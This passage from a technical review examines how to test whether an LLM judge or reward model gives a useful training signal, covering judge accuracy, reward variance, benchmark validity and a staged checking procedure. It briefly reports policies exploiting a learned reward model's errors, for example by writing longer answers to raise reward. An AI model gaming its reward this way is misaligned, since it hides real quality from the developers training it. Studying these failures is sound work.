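A mild bias can outweigh correctness's lead of 7.2. If the judge picks the longer answer in 60% of the 82 uninformative pairs, longer answers win 49.2 of them and lose 32.8. This gives length a lead of 16.4, more than twice that of correctness.

The figure of 18 also assumes that the policy has the same 10% chance on every problem. If it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its average is still 10%, but no problem yields an informative pair. The average score therefore can't show how many pairs are informative, so a developer has to sample several answers to each prompt. Even with a 10% chance on every problem, 43% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer.

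To estimate the judge's accuracy, the developer needs informative pairs with known winners. With 200 of them and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6 points either way. At 18 informative pairs in 100, finding 200 means checking about 1,100 pairs. Each should come from a different prompt, since pairs that share an answer also share its peculiarities and make the estimate look more precise than it is. A verifier can find these pairs cheaply. For essays, experts have to decide which answer is better before anyone can test the judge, and the test is only as good as their verdicts.

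### Judging when correct answers are rare

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a reason not to assume that the judge's accuracy on easy problems, where informative pairs are plentiful, carries over to hard ones.

Ji and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answer 15,336 questions from four reasoning benchmarks many times each. They used the share of correct answers to measure how hard each question was for the model. The same model then acted as the judge, ranking the written reasoning behind several answers to a question without seeing the final answers. They measured how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

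On the questions with the fewest correct answers, the judge did this less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy rose steeply as correct answers became more common. The fitted curve was halfway through its rise above chance when 14.7% of answers were correct (95% interval 14.3% to 15.1%).

The judge might do better when it sees more correct answers together. To test this, Ji and colleagues showed it exactly two correct and six wrong answers to each of 12,184 questions. The pattern remained, and half the rise was complete at 12.2%. They conclude that questions with few correct answers also tend to produce wrong answers that are hard to tell from correct ones.

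The threshold depends on the type of question and on which model wrote the answers, so developers can't simply look it up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it was 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones. When DeepSeek judged answers by another model, Mimo v2.5, DeepSeek's average accuracy was 85% whether or not Mimo had used its optional reasoning mode. With the mode on, accuracy rose steeply with the share of correct answers, as before, but it hardly varied with the mode off.

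Ji and colleagues studied how to select answers and did not train a policy. But their result matters for the count of informative pairs, because a policy that is rarely right produces few of them, and the judge may also be least accurate on those.

A judge can be useful for training even if it gets part of the order wrong. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) ranked answers with a rubric based on an existing document. The judge had access to the document, yet its order had a correlation of only 0.34 with a reference order. But for DPO, the method pairs only the best answer with the worst, and the judge put most of these pairs in the right order. A developer should measure accuracy on the pairs the algorithm will use. The same judge might be much less suitable for GRPO, which uses every answer in the group.

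### How far apart the rewards are

When a reward model supplies the training signal, correct order may not be enough for fast learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the rewards also have to be far enough apart. Their measure is reward variance, the spread of the rewards given to answers that the policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

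Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, whereas reward variance depends on how far apart the rewards are. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 put three equally likely answers in the same order as rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, but the variance of the first set is 1,600 times as large.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO raise the probability of answers with above-average rewards. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, none is far above average and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

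$$\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$$

ignoring terms that depend on the policy and the size of the improvement. With 1,600 times less variance, this minimum time is about 12 times as long.

They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training can be fast with one that gives a single excellent answer a high reward and misorders almost everything else. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but a milder version of the effect also appeared in experiments with real language models.

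Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several sources of reward. They used an existing reward model in place of true human preferences, so they could measure accuracy exactly. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing their variance.

| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers in an existing dataset |
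|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with the gaps reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward with reduced gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. One of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data. Its advantage didn't last, because in longer runs the policy can exploit a learned model's errors until the true reward levels off or falls.

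Across six of these sources (five learned reward models and the true reward with the gaps reduced), the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because the altered true reward was perfectly accurate and had the lowest variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

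High variance doesn't help if the order is wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with RM-Gemma-2B raised its reward the most, but the reward model was inaccurate and these policies didn't gain the most true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, so a developer has to measure variance on the policy that will be trained.

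Converting rewards into ranks, or dividing them by their standard deviation as GRPO does, avoids the slow learning that small reward gaps cause. But high variance alone is weak evidence that the order will improve the model, because a forced ranking of equally good answers also has high variance.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to DPO and use it to choose training prompts. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, and a reward model gives the probability that each would beat each of the others. Preference variance is the variance of those probabilities:

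$$\mathrm{PVar}[x] = \mathrm{Var}_{y,\,y'}\big[\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big]$$

If every answer has the same reward, every probability is one half and the variance is zero. The variance can be at most 0.25. If four of five answers have the same reward and the fifth has a reward 3 higher, the variance is about 0.08. Guo and colleagues compare the prompts "Are you an AI assistant?", which usually gets similar answers, and "How to hack a computer?", which may get anything from a refusal to detailed help.

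Their experiments are better evidence than their theorem, which states that a prompt with low preference variance can produce only a small DPO update. The theorem calculates this variance from the policy's own probabilities instead of the reward model's. At the start of training, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so all those probabilities are one half and the variance is zero. But DPO's first updates generally aren't zero, so the theorem can't hold as stated when the verdicts come from an outside judge.

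Guo and colleagues sorted prompts by preference variance and trained on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. They used the same reward model to select the prompts and to choose a winning and a losing answer for each. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Starting model | Source of the prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
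| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The top half beat the bottom half in every row, by 1.1 to 4.3 points. Even so, the prompts with the least variance trained a model nearly as good as the others did.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues used the verdicts that came with UltraFeedback. They call these human annotations, although language models scored the answers in that dataset. Training on the tenth of the prompts with the highest preference variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on the full dataset and 24.8% before training. They did not compare this with training on a random tenth, so some of the gain over the full dataset may have come from using less data.

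Preference variance can show that a reward model separates the policy's answers, but not that it orders them correctly. If a reward model scored confident errors far above other answers, preference variance would be high on the prompts where the reward model does the most damage.

### Probing what a judge can see

If a judge looks at images, a developer can check whether the relevant quality is present in its visual encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2025) calls an encoder rankable for an attribute such as age if some fixed weighting of those numbers sorts pictures in the right order. A linear probe, a simple regression that leaves the encoder unchanged, finds the weights in a minute or two, whereas retraining the encoder takes between 1 and 24 hours.

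The table gives rank correlations with the true order, averaged over seven encoders. Untrained encoders show how much a probe can recover from simple features of the pictures.

| Attribute | Untrained encoder | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Adience dataset | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Head nodding up or down | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
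| Head turned left or right | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Head tilted to one side | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

Retrained encoders can rank pictures by head tilt well, even though the linear probe suggests they can't. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a task is unlearnable, but it is a warning about a judge whose encoder will stay frozen. For head tilt, three versions of CLIP scored between 0.02 and 0.09, while another encoder, DINOv2, scored 0.51.

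A successful probe doesn't guarantee a good judge either, because the judge may not use the information when it compares two answers. The probe also ranks pictures, while a judge of spatial reasoning may have to rank written claims about one picture.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, which measures how often it picks the better of two existing answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) noted that it was still unclear whether this accuracy predicts the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve measures of reward models against the results of full training runs using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with people comparing the trained chatbots.

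Since then, the evidence has suggested that benchmarks better predict how well a reward model selects answers than how well it trains a policy. In best-of-N selection, a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its accuracy scores predict best-of-N results well, but describes high accuracy as necessary and not sufficient for RLHF. This difference fits Razin and colleagues' theory, in which best-of-N needs only the right order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however small the gaps between its rewards.

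*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained policies using reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy generally produced better chatbots, but not always. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With the 7B model, for instance, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much steadier with the 72B model.

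*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a weak link between benchmark scores and later results, even for best-of-N. The rank correlation for its own benchmark was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, and for two rival benchmarks it was only 0.03 to 0.14. The published values are consistent with a comparison of just six reward models, and with six, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to rule out chance by the usual standard. These correlations can't show that the benchmarks are useless, or that one is better than another.

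Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, built reward models for answers about images by training a small scoring layer to prefer a real caption to an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. Two models trained on different kinds of alteration scored about the same on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed more on detecting invented details (72.0% and 78.4%).

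Li and colleagues then used their reward models to choose among sixteen answers per prompt. A reward model's benchmark score did not predict how much its choices helped. On one set of hard questions, the reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter network beat a majority vote by 10.8 points, while the one built on an 8-billion-parameter network beat it by 7.2, despite having a higher benchmark score. On two other sets, the majority vote did better than the reward model.

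Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found a correlation above 0.9 between a benchmark and best-of-N results for judges that write out their verdicts. A benchmark may separate judges of widely different ability but still fail to rank a few similar ones.

Li and colleagues got better results with a more direct approach, retraining the scoring layer on the policy's own answers, which a program had labelled. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower among those the new reward model chose than among the policy's default captions, although the model scored lower on the benchmark than the ones it replaced. They advise testing how well a reward model picks the best of the policy's own answers.

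### Predicting success from the starting model or the task

Other forecasts focus on the policy. One measure they use is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A policy that is right 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@16 of about 81%, so training has correct answers to reinforce. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that pass@k at large $k$ predicts which starting model will do best after training on mathematics with a verifier. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that models with a higher pass@k before this kind of training generally have a higher pass@k afterwards.

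These results support checking whether the model's samples include correct answers. But a verifier ranked the answers, so we can't tell from pass@k whether a fallible judge would recognise the correct ones.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing ranking feedback on an open-ended task. It scored three models on how well they could distinguish good answers from bad ones, then trained them on medical conversations with rewards based on rubrics. The results broadly followed the scores, but three models can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. The forecast also compared models on one task, whereas a developer may need to know which of several tasks is suitable for training.

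*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) presents an index that compares tasks. It used language models to assess 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations. Tasks that need a physical body score zero. The others are rated from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, such as how easily someone can verify the result and whether software can simulate the setting. The average rating is then rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Data entry clerks score highest of any occupation, at 76.

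Three language models produced very similar indices, with correlations of at least 0.965 between the main model and the other two. This shows that the models applied the criteria in much the same way, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are right. The main results include no comparison with actual training runs, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave checks against observed automation to later work.

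Averaging is also a poor way to combine conditions that must all hold. A task with the lowest mark for verification and the highest on everything else would score 87.5, even though nobody could tell good attempts from bad ones. The index also doesn't include how often a particular policy succeeds, so a developer can't use it to determine whether that policy will produce informative pairs.

### Orders that training does not absorb

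A trained model may reflect an order only weakly, even when the order is correct and provides plenty of informative pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) checked whether trained models give the better answer in a pair a higher probability than the worse one. Most of the models tested did so for less than 60% of pairs on common datasets.

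Part of the reason is that training starts from a model with an order of its own. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers the winner $w$ to the loser $l$, perfect training with DPO or RLHF would give

$$\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose both answers have 200 tokens, and the starting model gives each of the loser's tokens about 10% more probability, on average, than each of the winner's. The whole losing answer is then about 190 million times as probable as the winning one. If 75% of judges prefer the winner and $\beta$ is 0.1, perfect training multiplies the winner's probability relative to the loser's by about 59,000, so the loser is still over 3,000 times as probable. The order would change only if more than about 87% of judges preferred the winner.

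Real training fell far short of even this target. For four well-known models, Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically order 93% to 99% of pairs correctly, but the models ordered only 40% to 42% correctly. The figures are low partly because preferred answers are often longer, and longer texts are less probable. Adjusted for length, they rose to 53% or 54%. In new DPO runs, the loss kept falling while most wrongly ordered pairs stayed wrong. Training mainly widened the gap on pairs the model already ordered correctly.

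These were models from 2024 or earlier, and a model can write better answers without reordering a fixed set of old ones. Chen and colleagues don't recommend this measure as a test of quality. Early in training, it rose with the win rate of the model's new answers, but the two moved in opposite directions once the model was far from its starting point. A developer should therefore judge a training run by the answers the model writes afterwards.

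Training can also fail because of the procedure used. *Preference learning made easy* (ICML 2025) compares methods that directly target a high win rate with others such as DPO. The direct methods have better theoretical properties but do worse in practice because they are harder to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that the verdicts were unsuitable, since they might have worked with a different learning rate or algorithm.

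### A procedure in order of cost

The evidence suggests starting with the checks that require the fewest resources. The sequence below combines the findings, and its stopping rules are rules of thumb.

| Check | What the developer does | What would stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer pairs | Asks the judge to compare about 200 pairs with a known winner | The judge does no better than guessing, or fails whenever the worse answer is longer |
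| The policy's own pairs | Samples eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts and finds the informative pairs | Informative pairs are too rare, or the judge can't order them |
| Best-of-N selection | Lets the judge pick one answer per prompt | The picks are no better than random ones |
| Short training run | Trains one policy on the judge's verdicts and another on random verdicts | The judge's verdicts bring no extra gain on an independent measure |

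The same known-answer pairs can be used for the repetition and swapped-order tests. With 200 pairs, a judge must be right on about 57% to be clearly better than chance. The better and worse answers should differ only in the quality being tested. When Li and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer captions written by people over captions written by a model, it scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives about 50%. The captions had also differed in author, length and style, and the reward model had learned those differences. Planting a single error in a good answer avoids this problem. A judge that can't find planted errors is unlikely to find subtler ones, but even one that can may miss the mistakes the policy makes on its own.

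The second check therefore uses the policy's own answers, and experts have to identify the better ones if no verifier exists. If the check fails because informative pairs are rare, easier prompts or a stronger starting model may supply more. If there are enough pairs but the judge orders them badly, the judge may need a reference answer, a rubric or a depth map. The project should stop if none of these changes helps. The developer should also look at which answers the judge prefers in the uninformative pairs, since a bias there can outweigh a modest preference for the right quality.

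The accuracy of best-of-N selection reflects both how often the policy produces good answers and how well the judge picks them out. If a policy is right 10% of the time on every prompt, a random pick from eight answers is right 10% of the time, and a perfect judge's pick is right 57% of the time. A judge whose picks are right 12% of the time achieves only 2 of the possible 47 percentage points of improvement. For tasks without a verifier, someone other than the judge has to assess the picks.

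A good result still can't show that order alone is enough for the goal. The judge picks separately for each prompt, but a trained policy may have to respond to many prompts in the same way, as in the ten-query example. The developer therefore has to score the trained policy on the goal itself, such as by how many problems it solves or how serious its errors are, rather than by its share of wins.

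The random verdicts in the last check matter because training can help for reasons unrelated to the order. Li and colleagues ran one round of DPO on a policy's own captions. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% when a reward model picked the pairs, and to 41.2% with random pairs. Random pairs therefore gave about 60% of the improvement that the reward model's pairs gave. Pairs labelled by a program did no better than random ones, at 41.4%. In Niu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a shuffled order among the correct answers also did almost as well as a real one.

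If true verdicts are available for some prompts, training a third policy on them can help find the cause of a failure. If this policy improves but the one trained on the judge's verdicts doesn't, that suggests the judge is bad. If neither improves, the cause may be the algorithm, its settings or a shortage of informative pairs. Each version needs several runs because results can vary widely between runs. Short runs can also miss failures, because a policy may start exploiting the judge's errors only later in training.

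We found no study that validates such a forecast across tasks. Existing tests compare reward models, starting models or prompts, usually on one kind of task. A proper test would run the checks on a few dozen varied tasks, record a prediction for each, and then train on all of them, including those that failed the checks. Otherwise nobody could tell how often the stopping rules reject a project that would have worked.
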